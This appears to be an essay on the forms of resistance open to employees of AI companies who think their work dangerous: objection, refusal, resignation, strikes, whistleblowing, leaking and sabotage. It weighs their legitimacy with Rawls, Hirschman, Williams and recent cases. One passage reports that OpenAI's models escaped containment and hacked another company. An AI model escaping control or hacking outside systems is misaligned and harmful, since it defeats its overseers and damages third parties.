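# How far employees of AI companies may go in resisting work they think dangerous

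## The forms of resistance and how to compare them

Employees of AI companies have publicly opposed their employers' projects since at least 2018. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) recounts that more than 4,000 Google employees signed a petition that year against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage with AI, and that Google announced it would not renew the contract. Objections have since widened from particular contracts to the development of advanced AI itself. According to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned in September 2026 from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and employees at several firms then urged their executives to pause development. What such employees may rightly do when asking fails is a question that soldiers, civil servants and engineers faced long before them.

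Suppose an engineer at an AI company reads an internal test report. She concludes that the next model is dangerous and that her managers mean to release it anyway. She could:

- object internally, to her manager, a safety team or the board;
- refuse the task openly and keep her job (*conscientious refusal*);
- leave and say publicly that the company's conduct is the reason (*protest resignation*);
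- sign a petition or open letter with many colleagues, addressed to management, government or the public (a *collective letter*);
- stop work jointly with colleagues to win a demand (a *strike*; a *research strike* stops only the work that would improve the main models);
- tell a regulator, or someone else able to act on the danger (*whistleblowing*);
- pass confidential documents to a journalist without authorisation, usually anonymously (*leaking*);
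- stay in the job and work slowly or badly on purpose (*obstruction*);
- damage the model or the experiments of her colleagues (*sabotage*, the extreme case of obstruction).

*Work-to-rule*, in which she does exactly what her contract requires and nothing more, is close to obstruction. An online post, *OpenAI employees now is the time to stop doing good work*, recommends something similar, arguing that staff at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, need not quit but are obliged to stop doing good work. *Seizure*, in which an employee takes control of the company's AI systems or decisions without authority, goes further than any act on the list.

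The list's order, from mild acts to drastic ones, changes with the feature being compared. Resigning costs the engineer her salary and an undetected leak costs her nothing, yet most people would call the leak the graver step. A lawful act can also do more harm than an unlawful one. A legal strike by ambulance workers can hurt more people than minor vandalism does, an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* takes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. It is better to compare the acts on five separate features. The entries on law describe the usual position in the United States.

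| Act | Open or secret | Alone or together | Lawful? | Whose work does it affect? | Who makes the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal objection | Open to managers | Either | Yes | Nobody's | Management |
| Conscientious refusal | Open | Usually alone | Usually, but she may lose her job | She withdraws part of her own | Management, which can reassign the task |
| Protest resignation | Open | Usually alone | Yes, if she keeps company secrets | She withdraws all of her own | Management |
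| Collective letter | Open, though some signatories stay anonymous | Together | Yes | Nobody's | Whoever receives it |
| Strike | Open | Together | Usually; protection from dismissal depends on the demand | Strikers withdraw their own | Management, under pressure |
| Whistleblowing | Either | Usually alone | Often; protection varies by statute | Nobody's directly | The regulator or the public |
| Leaking | Secret | Usually alone | Usually a breach of contract, sometimes of law | Nobody's directly | The public, though she alone chooses what it learns |
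| Working slowly on purpose | Usually secret | Either | Usually a breach of duty, seldom a crime | Her own, and that of colleagues who rely on it | She does, in part |
| Sabotage | Secret | Either | Usually a crime | Other people's | She does |
| Seizure, for contrast | Either | Either | No | Everyone's | She does, entirely |

Some of these entries cover quite different cases. Whistleblowing can be open or anonymous. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) examines thirty cases from 1978 to 2020, of which only 13% involved an anonymous report. The legal protection for a strike depends on its purpose. US labour law protects *concerted activity*, which means employees acting together over their working conditions. According to Astral Codex Ten, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, AI employees who strike over an issue unconnected with the workplace do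 nothing illegal, but they lose their protection against being fired.

The last column is the hardest to fill in. A striker, for example, withholds only her own work, and management remains free to refuse the demand. But if the company cannot replace the strikers, that freedom may be worth little. Philosophers of protest have long debated this point as a question of persuasion and coercion. Some hold that civil protesters may only try to change their opponents' minds and may not impose burdens to make them give way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this view with that of Martin Luther King, who thought that appeals to conscience needed some coercive power behind them and that such pressure was compatible with nonviolence. If King was right, an act that puts pressure on managers can still leave the decision to them. Sabotage is different in kind, because managers still make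 decisions but those decisions no longer determine what happens.

### Legitimacy, and three things it is not

An act is legitimate, in the sense used here, if the person doing it has the standing to do it. A nurse who thinks an operation is reckless may decline to assist, and may report the surgeon. She may not lock the operating theatre on her own opinion alone, or at least she needs a far stronger case to do so. Legitimacy depends on whose decision it was, and people often confuse it with whether the act was legal, sensible or had good results.

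*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy may not violate any statute. An engineer who reports such a release could therefore find that a law written to protect people who report crimes does not cover her, and that she has broken a confidentiality agreement. It would be odd to conclude that she was wrong to warn anyone, because her standing to speak does not depend on whether legislators have addressed the subject.

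An act of resistance can be legitimate and achieve nothing. Sofia Liguori worked at Google DeepMind in London on software that routes power through electricity grids. HR NEWS reports that in February 2026 she helped to organise a demonstration outside the office against military uses of AI. Few people would deny that employees have the standing to do this. In April Google announced a classified contract with the Pentagon, and in October Liguori resigned, saying that she and her colleagues should have gone on strike. Conversely, an employee who secretly corrupted a training run might stop a dangerous model, but her success would not show that she had the right to make that choice.

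Prudence concerns whether the act is wise, for her and for her cause. The political philosopher John Rawls distinguished this from whether one has a right to act. In *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an extract from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he wrote that we may act "within our rights but nevertheless unwisely" if our protest only provokes harsh retaliation. Disclosure harmed the whistleblower's career in 43 to 57% of the thirty cases mentioned above, and four people received death threats. These cases all left a public record, so the rate among whistleblowers in general may be quite different. Prudence can even conflict with consideration for an employer. It is more considerate to complain internally and go outside only if that fails, but Astral Codex Ten calls this a classic mistake, because the company can easily guess who made the disclosure.

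### Hirschman and Rawls

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) supplies some of the vocabulary for this subject. When a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse, people can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or they can complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty holds people back from leaving and so gives voice time to work, while the possibility of exit gives complaints their force. In these terms, internal objections and collective letters are voice. A protest resignation combines exit with voice, and a strike is a temporary exit that the strikers offer to end if their conditions are met.

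Hirschman began with customers who stop buying a product, a case that fits employment poorly. *Hirschman and Voice* stresses that an employer's relation to its employees differs fundamentally from a firm's relation to its customers, above all because of the power in employment. A manufacturer cannot dismiss a dissatisfied buyer. Hirschman's scheme also has no obvious place for someone who stays, says nothing and does bad work. Exit also works differently when a product may endanger everyone. An engineer who leaves an AI company over a risk of global catastrophe still faces that risk, whereas a customer who changes brands escapes the bad product. Hirschman saw this difficulty with public goods, whose effects people cannot escape by ceasing to help produce them.

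Rawls is more useful on the manner of resistance. He defines civil disobedience as a "public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law", usually with the aim of changing a law or government policy. Those who practise it address the majority's sense of justice, act openly and accept the legal penalty to show their sincerity. Conscientious refusal is failure to comply with a more or less direct legal order. The refuser may have religious reasons that she does not expect others to share, and she need not hope to change anything. Rawls calls it conscientious evasion when she can conceal her non-compliance, as when someone secretly breaks a fugitive slave law. He thinks civil disobedience should normally wait until lawful appeals have failed, but a soldier need not carry out an inherently evil command while he waits for a higher authority to hear his appeal.

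In an office, an engineer who tells her manager that she will not build a feature is refusing, and one who keeps finding reasons to put it off is evading. But Rawls's account is hard to apply to employees. He wrote about citizens of a nearly just democracy who accept its constitution, and asked when a minority may disobey laws that a majority has made. Employees did not elect their managers. They agreed to a contract, which they can end far more easily than a citizen can change countries. An engineer therefore seems to have less obligation to obey a company rule than a citizen has to obey a law.

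But the same comparison also counts against her. Most of the people an AI system could harm or help don't work at the company, and an elected government may have chosen to let the company proceed. If so, she overrides that government as well as her boss when she stops the work in secret. Rawls also reserved civil disobedience mainly for plain violations of basic liberties. He left disputes over economic policy to ordinary politics because they rest on "theoretical and speculative beliefs", and a dispute over what a future AI system will do looks much more like those than like the denial of a vote.

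Later philosophers have questioned how much openness a principled act needs. Edward Snowden secretly copied classified files on US surveillance and later took public responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William Scheuerman and Kimberley Brownlee count this as civil disobedience. Candice Delmas prefers to call covert acts uncivil, as she does leaks and sabotage, and to judge separately whether each act is justified. Her usage has an advantage for comparing forms of resistance, because secrecy can count against an act without settling whether it is justified.

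### Two kinds of danger

Employees who resist fear different things. Some fear loss of control, meaning that advanced AI systems will act against human intentions and nobody will be able to stop them. The Irish Times reported that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade at more than 10%. Coxon said he had grown more worried after OpenAI's models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI disclosed the incident in July 2026.

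Others, including Liguori, fear that customers, particularly armed forces, will do harm with systems that work exactly as intended. She told the broadcaster Democracy Now! that the danger lies in "a specific human choice", and she thinks the attention given to rogue models lets executives avoid responsibility for decisions they are making now. Google rejects the premise that its technology is harming civilians. HR NEWS reports that, by Liguori's own account, many of her colleagues accept military work because they think the West must defend itself against Russia and China.

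The difference affects which acts make sense. Harmful use usually involves a contract and a customer, so employees can demand that the company cancel a particular contract, as they did over Project Maven. Their opponents often agree with them about the facts but disagree about the politics. Loss of control is a danger in the company's main business, training more capable models, and the dispute is largely about how likely a catastrophe is. In both cases, refusing a task also works less well than one might expect. Liguori's power-grid project was about as harmless as AI research gets, so she had no objectionable task to refuse. A researcher who fears loss of control may find that nearly every task contributes to it.

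### Why AI companies are unusual

In most workplace disputes the employer can find other staff. But the best AI researchers are so scarce that competition for them has driven some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, writes Curi (2026) in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*. This scarcity gives them *leverage*, the harm that employees can do to a company by withdrawing their work or support. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) cites a similar argument by Haydn Belfield, who attributes the success of earlier activism to the shortage of AI talent and to a coherent culture among those who have it. Only a small group has this leverage, however, and it may not last. Astral Codex Ten warns that AI could begin to make the researchers obsolete as soon as 2027. Leverage also doesn't protect everybody. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three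 employees whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information, an accusation that the same blog considers false. Nor is leverage evidence of legitimacy, since a researcher whom the company cannot replace has more power than a clerk but not necessarily more right to decide.

AI companies pay their employees partly in shares, and OpenAI and Anthropic both plan stock-market listings within a year or so. An employee who warns the public may therefore lower the value of her own shares, which makes such warnings more believable but probably rarer. Competition weakens the effect of any single protest, because rival firms, including Chinese ones, can continue work that one company gives up. Executives also fear that an agreement among companies to slow down would breach antitrust law, according to The Irish Times.

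Outsiders also cannot easily inspect an AI system, and *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says trade secrecy and copyright further obstruct disclosure, which is part of its case for relying on whistleblowers. Staff see test results and near misses long before anyone else does, and they talk to each other. When Coxon published his reasons for leaving, one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that "it's what we've all been saying", and that the only change was that the public could now hear it.

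## Arguing inside the company: the case for going no further

The Anthropic employee who thought Coxon had told the public nothing new was describing dissent that had so far stayed inside the company. Many managers think it should stay there, as do some of the worried employees. In their view, an engineer who believes a project is dangerous should tell her manager, then a safety team and, if necessary, the board. If these people hear her out and go ahead anyway, she should do the work properly or leave without campaigning against them. This view allows a great deal of argument but rules out any attempt to reverse the decision once she has lost.

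### Who answers for the decision

In October 2018, a few months after the protests over Project Maven, an interviewer asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, whether employees had influenced the company's decision not to compete for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract. He replied that staff had a lot of voice, "but we don't run the company by holding referendums", according to Business Insider's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says employee protests against the company's work* (2018). He called their opinion an important input, which Google weighed along with the wider debate among AI researchers.

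The argument behind this remark is about accountability. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, the directors appoint the chief executive and can dismiss him, and courts can punish the company if it breaks the law. If a release goes badly, somebody identifiable has to answer for it. Engineers who block a release answer to nobody for what the world loses as a result, and colleagues who think they are mistaken cannot vote them out. An engineer may understand one alarming test better than any director, but that expertise doesn't settle the matter, because the decision to release also depends on other evidence, much of which she has not seen.

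Google's later statements leave less room for dissent. In April 2024 it fired 28 workers who had protested against its cloud contract with Israel. A day later, Quartz reported, Pichai told staff not to "debate politics" at the office. He wrote in *Building for our AI future* that "this is a business" and not a place to use the company "as a personal platform". In April 2026 more than 560 employees asked him to walk away from talks on classified military work. Google signed the contract the same day. Kent Walker, Alphabet's head of global affairs, then told staff that Google had "proudly worked with defence departments since Google's earliest days", according to the Financial Times' *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract*. The letter can hardly have influenced a contract signed within hours, although employees had been petitioning Google's chief scientist on the subject since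 February.

One can object that managers answer mainly to owners, who want a return on their money, while most of the people a dangerous model could hurt own no shares. Courts can act only where a law applies, and usually only after the harm, which is too late if the harm is a catastrophe. Defenders of managerial authority can accept all this and reply that a gap in managers' accountability does not make employees accountable, and that if regulation is thin, legislators should write more of it.

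That argument is a good reply to an engineer who wants to stop the release herself, but a weaker one to an engineer who wants to inform a director or a regulator. It relies on directors and regulators to keep managers in check, and they cannot act on problems they don't know about.

### What happens to an internal report

Companies do provide channels for raising concerns internally. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI treats AI safety concerns as a separate category from ordinary misconduct and invites reports of problems the policy doesn't list. Staff have also had an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, since April 2024. OpenAI forbids retaliation and, according to its website, recognises employees' right to go to government agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, and California's attorney general. In *OpenAI Expands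 Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, rated the policy the most comprehensive among leading developers.

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three main channels: an emergency system for potentially harmful uses of the company's services, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework that ties the safeguards it must have to how capable its models are. According to AIWI, reports of breaches go to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan when AIWI wrote its analysis. A report about the officer himself goes to Anthropic's president. Both recipients are therefore senior figures in the company that the complaint concerns.

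Other developers disclose less. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said it had a whistleblowing policy but did not publish it, and the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer. A Google spokesperson said in October 2026 that the company has "dedicated channels for employees to safely raise any concerns" and strict rules against retaliation (Paul, *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts*).

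Staff don't necessarily believe such assurances. Liguori told the BBC that her colleagues feared retaliation and felt watched, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. AIWI claims to have evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their employers' whistleblowing policies, though it campaigns for companies to publish those policies and so has a stake in the question. Confidentiality protects the person who reports, but it also means outsiders learn of her report only if the company discloses it or she takes it further herself.

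A channel for reporting breaches can enforce only the promises a company still has in force. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic at first committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and it no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. An employee who saw training continue without the required safeguards could once have reported a breach, but the same conduct might now comply with the policy.

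The objection that racing companies will not heed internal warnings is most persuasive here. Managers may fully agree with a warning and still think that stopping alone would achieve nothing. In Anthropic's defence, it changed the policy in public, and a company may be unwilling to make any voluntary promise that it cannot revise when its rivals refuse to follow. Such promises have also had effects outside the companies. GovAI counts 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks, and says the frameworks served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. Drew notes in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that two of these laws, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, require protection for whistleblowers.

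### Order and secrets

Companies also depend on people doing what they have agreed to do. If engineers decide for themselves which instructions and confidentiality rules to follow, their colleagues cannot plan around their work and have to wonder what they will do with shared files.

Secrecy matters more at an AI company than at most others. A trained model is a set of numbers, its weights, which a thief can copy and nobody can take back. To protect them, a company has to restrict access and treat any unauthorised copying as a breach, whatever the motive, because a conscientious employee who copies files looks just like a spy who does. OpenAI gave mishandling of sensitive information as its reason for the October 2026 dismissals. People who think advanced AI could kill everyone have a particular reason to want such rules, since a stolen model may end up with someone more reckless.

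But companies keep much more than weights secret. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026, wrote that staff were scared to speak about AI safety because their contracts forbid public criticism of the company. According to AIWI, OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy only after revelations about its highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses. The danger of theft justifies strict rules about weights and perhaps about training methods, but it doesn't justify hiding the existence of a contract or an employee's opinion that her company is moving too fast.

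A company can also make exceptions for employees who openly refuse some work. OpenAI said in early March 2026 that it would not ask employees to support Pentagon projects if they did not want to. A manager can plan around someone who announces what she will not do, so the need for order is a much stronger argument against secret non-compliance than against open refusal. Defenders of that argument can fairly answer that employees sometimes misjudge which details are harmless, and that a disclosure that seems to concern only safety may help a competitor or an attacker.

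### Elected governments and engineers

Military work raises a different question of authority. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to sign a Pentagon contract unless the government guaranteed that it would not use the company's tools for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. OpenAI then made its own deal, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, defended by answering questions on X. He wrote that he did not believe "unelected leaders of private companies should have as much power as our democratically ...". Slashdot covers the exchange in *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic*.

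A few days later, Altman applied the point to his own staff, telling a company meeting, "You do not get to make operational decisions," according to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*. An employee might think the strike on Iran was good and the invasion of Venezuela bad, he said, but "You don't get to weigh in on that", according to a person familiar with the meeting, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*. He held himself to the same rule. Decisions about national security should come from a democratically elected process, he said in TechRadar's *‘Find a way to work together’*, and "not me, and not the CEO of some other lab".

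If Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has no standing to choose which wars his country fights with AI, one of his engineers has even less. Voters cannot remove her as they can a president. Altman said it would be "bad for society" if companies stopped working for the government because they disapproved of whoever was in charge, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says ‘Government Should Be More Powerful Than Corporations.’ Which Government?*. An engineer who claims a right to block this administration's weapons has to grant the same right to colleagues who would block the next administration's arms control.

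But democratic control depends on what voters know, and they know little about this field. The Pentagon asked OpenAI for a system with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that seldom declines a request. The public found out only because The Intercept sued for the records (Biddle 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). The legal limits may also be looser than they sound. Legal experts told Nolan (2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*) that US authorities can lawfully buy personal data from brokers and feed it to AI systems, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance. Google's contract permits any lawful use, and one expert reads it as obliging the company to remove technical safeguards that stand in the government's way.

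Altman makes exceptions. He said OpenAI would switch its system off if the government broke the rules of the contract, and Semafor reported that he pledged not to conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, because it "violates the Constitution". If an executive may refuse a lawful order on constitutional grounds, it is hard to see why an employee may never do so. Altman could reply that OpenAI states its conditions openly and the Pentagon is free to reject them, whereas an engineer who quietly disables a feature gives it no such choice.

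Gizmodo's question, "Which Government?", is also hard to answer for a researcher in London, who may have no vote in the country whose army uses her work. And the argument has little bearing on loss of control. Governments have mostly allowed companies to train more capable models and have not ordered them to, so an engineer who objects is disagreeing with her employer's decision.

Even where the argument is strongest, it establishes who may decide on the use of force, but not whether any particular person must help. An elected government may buy AI for its army, but it does not follow that an engineer must work for it, and she can resign without overruling anyone.

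### Influence from inside

Some safety researchers stay at companies whose plans alarm them because they think they can do more good there. A model's safety depends on hundreds of small decisions, such as which tests to run, what score counts as a failure and which results go into the report to senior managers. A worried employee can influence many of these decisions. If she attacks the company in public, her managers may stop letting her speak to journalists or stop inviting her to important meetings. If all the worried employees leave, only the less worried will remain to make these decisions.

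It is hard to check how often arguing inside the company works, because when an insider talks her colleagues out of a reckless release, usually nobody outside hears of it. The public record therefore consists largely of failures. Alex Turner of Google DeepMind spent two months trying to prevent the Pentagon contract. He later wrote that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign such a deal, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. The Next Web reported that Liguori said the main response to employees' concerns had been to encourage them to trust the leadership to sign good contracts.

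To argue inside the company, employees also need to know what it is doing and have somewhere to discuss it. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune that many colleagues did not know about the contract because Google had never clearly announced it to them. Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over Project Maven, said the company responded to protests against the project by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network.

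In March 2026, Altman apologised for OpenAI's Pentagon deal, calling it "sloppy and opportunistic", and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Employees had objected internally, but customers had also boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee had resigned. If everyone had followed the advice to argue inside and go no further, much of that pressure would have been missing.

Working at one company for years can change the judgement that was supposed to make staying worthwhile. After five years an employee has friends there, company shares whose value depends on the next model, and a sense of what is normal learned from colleagues who also chose to stay. She can always tell herself that her influence will matter more next year, so no single decision seems a reason to leave. Politicians may also take her presence as a sign that the experts have the danger under control.

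Leaving distorts judgement too, because somebody who has publicly predicted disaster has a reputation to defend. People who stay can still speak out, as Evan Hubinger did when he gave his alarming estimate while working at Anthropic. An employee who distrusts her own future reasoning could decide in advance what would make her leave, such as the release of a model that had failed a particular test, and tell a friend outside the company.

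## Refusing the work or resigning: the case for withdrawing one's own labour

Suppose the company releases the model that failed the test, and the employee who had promised herself she would leave must decide whether to go. She can refuse to work on the model and keep her job, or she can resign. People who disagree about strikes, leaks and sabotage mostly agree that she may do either, because nobody has to contribute their own labour to something they think gravely wrong.

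They can agree on this because withdrawal takes little from anyone else. If an employee stops writing training code, her manager can reassign the work, and colleagues who think she is mistaken can carry on. Governments and customers keep every option they had except the use of her time. She also needs less certainty than she would for sabotage, because if she has misjudged the danger, the harm is limited to her losing a job and the company losing an engineer, which is a common loss for a company.

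The right to refuse work or resign has limits. A nurse may decline to assist at an operation but should not walk out halfway through it. Similarly, if only one engineer understands the system that monitors a model for escape attempts, she should hand it over before she leaves. A right to refuse a task also does not include a right to the salary that goes with it. An employer may fairly offer other work or, if there is none, end the contract, although the law sometimes protects people who refuse.

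### Complicity and integrity

It is harder to show that she *ought* to withdraw. One argument is that by staying she becomes complicit, meaning that she shares responsibility for a wrong because she knowingly contributes to it. The philosopher Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that no single crew made a noticeable difference. He argues that each crew member was still responsible for what the crews did together, because they had all knowingly joined in a common project. Training a large AI model resembles the bombing in that hundreds of people may contribute, and the model would exist without any one of them.

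Contributions also differ in how closely they are connected to the wrong. Catholic moral theologians judge people who share a wrongdoer's aim more severely than people who merely help, and they are more lenient still when the help is remote. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, so he helped directly with the thing he feared. Liguori's work on electricity grids was a long way from any weapon. Yet she told The Intercept that she could no longer stand working for a company that was going to help kill people (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She objected to belonging to the company, not to a particular task. Some critics of the AI companies go further and argue that respectable staff who do only harmless work still make their colleagues' harmful work look more acceptable.

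Another consideration is integrity, which concerns the employee's own commitments rather than the people she might harm. The philosopher Bernard Williams illustrated it with a story in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George has a new doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, he has small children, and the family is under strain because his wife has to support them. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons and wants to decline. The older man replies that the research will go on without him, and that the job will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and will pursue the work with more zeal.

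A utilitarian, who judges acts by their total consequences, would say George should accept, since his family will be better off and the weapons will arrive more slowly. Williams objected that this answer comes too easily. It counts George's opposition to the weapons as one more consequence, a bad feeling he will have at work, and makes him as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for what he does himself. Williams thought that each of us is specially responsible for our own acts, and that if George has to drop his deepest beliefs whenever other people's plans change the total consequences, his actions no longer come from his own convictions.

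One can object that George keeps his conscience clear while other people bear the consequences. If the zealous chemist develops a worse weapon, George's principles won't help its victims. Williams himself didn't treat integrity as absolute. In a companion story, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen villagers from execution by shooting a twentieth himself, and Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should do so. High stakes can therefore outweigh integrity, and someone who believes AI may kill everyone thinks far more than nineteen lives are at stake.

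George's case fits some AI employees better than others. George thinks it wrong to work on chemical and biological weapons at all, much as Liguori thinks it wrong to help armies kill. A researcher who fears loss of control usually objects to what this training, at this speed, may lead to, not to training models as such. Since her objection is about consequences, she can hardly ignore the consequences of her own departure, including who will replace her.

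### What one departure changes

The older chemist answers George with an argument from replaceability, which AI employees also face. After the online appeal *Do you work at an AI lab?* urged them to quit, one reader, who put the chance that AI will kill everyone above 50%, replied that a replacement would probably be almost as good at the research and care far less about the risk. The reader added that it might be better to have worried people still employed there when staff try to persuade their bosses to pause.

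When an employee leaves, the effect is the harm her work does minus the harm a replacement's work would do, plus the harm avoided by the delay while her post is empty, plus the effect of the public signal her departure sends, minus the influence she gives up.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a capabilities engineer, whose work makes models more powerful, adds 10 units of harm a year by bringing dangerous systems closer. If she left, her replacement would add 9 a year. The company would need three months to fill the post, which would avoid a quarter of those 9 units, or 2.25. Her published reasons for leaving would make some colleagues and legislators more careful, preventing another 2 units. If she stayed, she would win an argument or two about testing, preventing 1 unit.

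A safety researcher's work might *prevent* 10 units a year, and her replacement's would prevent 6. The empty post loses a quarter of 6, or 1.5. Her signal is worth 3 because journalists pay more attention when a safety specialist leaves, but she also gives up influence worth 3 because managers listened to her more.

| Harm prevented by leaving, first year (invented units) | Capabilities engineer | Safety researcher |
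|---|---|---|
| Difference from the replacement | +1 | −4 |
| Post empty for three months | +2.25 | −1.5 |
| Public signal | +2 | +3 |
| Influence given up | −1 | −3 |
| Total | +4.25 | −5.5 |

On these figures, the engineer does some good by leaving and the researcher does harm. But more than half of the engineer's first-year total comes from the vacancy, which doesn't recur. From the second year, when her replacement is at work, the gain of 1 cancels the lost influence of 1. If she leaves without giving her reasons, she loses the signal and the first-year total falls to 2.25. If the reader who wanted worried people inside the company is right, her influence may be worth 6 rather than 1, which would make the total −0.75, and she should stay.

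The researcher's result depends on whether her work does any good. Some critics think that much of the safety research inside AI companies mainly makes models easier to sell, so that more powerful ones arrive sooner. Suppose her work prevents 4 units of harm a year but causes 6 by speeding up AI development, while a replacement's would prevent 3 and cause 6. She then does 2 units of net harm a year, and the replacement would do 3. Leaving adds 1 unit of harm, the vacancy prevents 0.75, and the signal and the lost influence cancel out as before. The net benefit of leaving is −0.25, or practically nothing. So even if she thinks her whole team does harm, this calculation gives her no clear case for quitting unless her departure sends a strong signal.

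The sum leaves out where the replacement comes from and what the departing employee does next. If the company hires the replacement from a rival, the rival then has a vacancy, and so on until someone new enters the field or a post stays empty. Because top researchers are scarce, a departure may slow the industry by more than it slows the company. An engineer who leaves to join a competitor has not withdrawn her labour from the race, whereas a safety researcher who continues her work at a non-profit may lose little of the good she was doing.

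In *Debate*, Ben argued for working at AI companies and Lawrence argued against it, though they had drawn their sides at random and did not necessarily believe what they argued. One of their disagreements was about how realistic the alternatives outside the companies are. Ben guessed that the companies employed about 100 safety researchers and 100 policy researchers, and that independent organisations could not absorb that many. He thought most would end up at another technology firm or a trading company. Lawrence thought that good outside work existed and that the pay kept people from taking it.

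They disagreed more sharply about staying in order to have influence. Ben thought a concrete plan for averting catastrophe could justify staying even if it had only a 10% chance of working. Lawrence did not deny this in principle, but he thought fewer than ten of the thousands of people who had joined a lab citing safety were in the kinds of situation Ben described. He also thought large salaries should make people suspicious of their own ethical reasons for staying, and he doubted that people keep promises to leave. Ben suggested an employee could appoint a board of three outsiders, meet them every quarter and agree to quit if two of them told her to. Lawrence did not expect anyone to accept such terms or be hired on them.

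Ben also conceded, against his own side, that if half the staff of a terrible project opposed it and had stayed to moderate it, the project would depend on its opponents' labour. Yet each of them could truthfully say that her own departure would change little. He suggested that opponents should never supply as much as 5% of such an organisation's resources. One person can reasonably consider whether she would be replaced, but this becomes a bad rule once a large part of the workforce relies on it.

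Robert O'Callahan, who worked at Google on tools for designing chips, reached a more modest conclusion. He resigned in September 2026 because his team aimed to make AI much cheaper and faster, and he thought AI was already progressing too fast. According to Financial Express' *'Want future work to be pro-human'*, he accepted that ending his own contribution would have a very small effect, but not no effect. A small benefit is enough to justify leaving if one also accepts the argument from integrity. Otherwise, the case for leaving depends mostly on the signal it sends, which one can judge only by looking at people who have left.

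### People who left

The Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat came to Los Alamos early in 1944 to help build the atomic bomb. He believed the Allies needed one to deter Hitler from using his. Late that year he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb programme, and he asked to leave. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project on grounds of conscience. The American security services suspected him of spying for the Soviet Union, and he had to keep his reasons from his colleagues. The work continued without him, and the United States bombed Hiroshima about eight months later. He campaigned against nuclear weapons for the next half century and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

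Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in silence, so his departure sent no signal, and the project was too large for the loss of one physicist to matter. His case is still instructive for AI companies, whose staff often justify their work by the danger that a less careful rival will get there first. Rotblat had joined for the same kind of reason, fearing that Germany would build the bomb first. When Germany dropped out, he noticed that his reason had gone, while nearly everyone around him carried on.

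Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. In May the two leaders of its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than humans, resigned on the same day. Ilya Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. Jan Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about its priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. It dissolved the team within days of the resignations, and Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month.

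Outsiders then learned that so many others had said so little because OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. A confidentiality clause forbade them to mention the promise, and those who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After Vox published the story, Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and would not do so. Within days, OpenAI released most former employees from the promise.

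Such agreements frighten individuals, and while they are in force, outsiders cannot tell a contented former employee from one who has signed away the right to complain. In February, when people asked William Saunders, another member of the superalignment team, why he had left, he answered "no comment". Kokotajlo's refusal, by contrast, showed people roughly how much he was willing to lose for the freedom to speak, which made his later warnings harder to dismiss.

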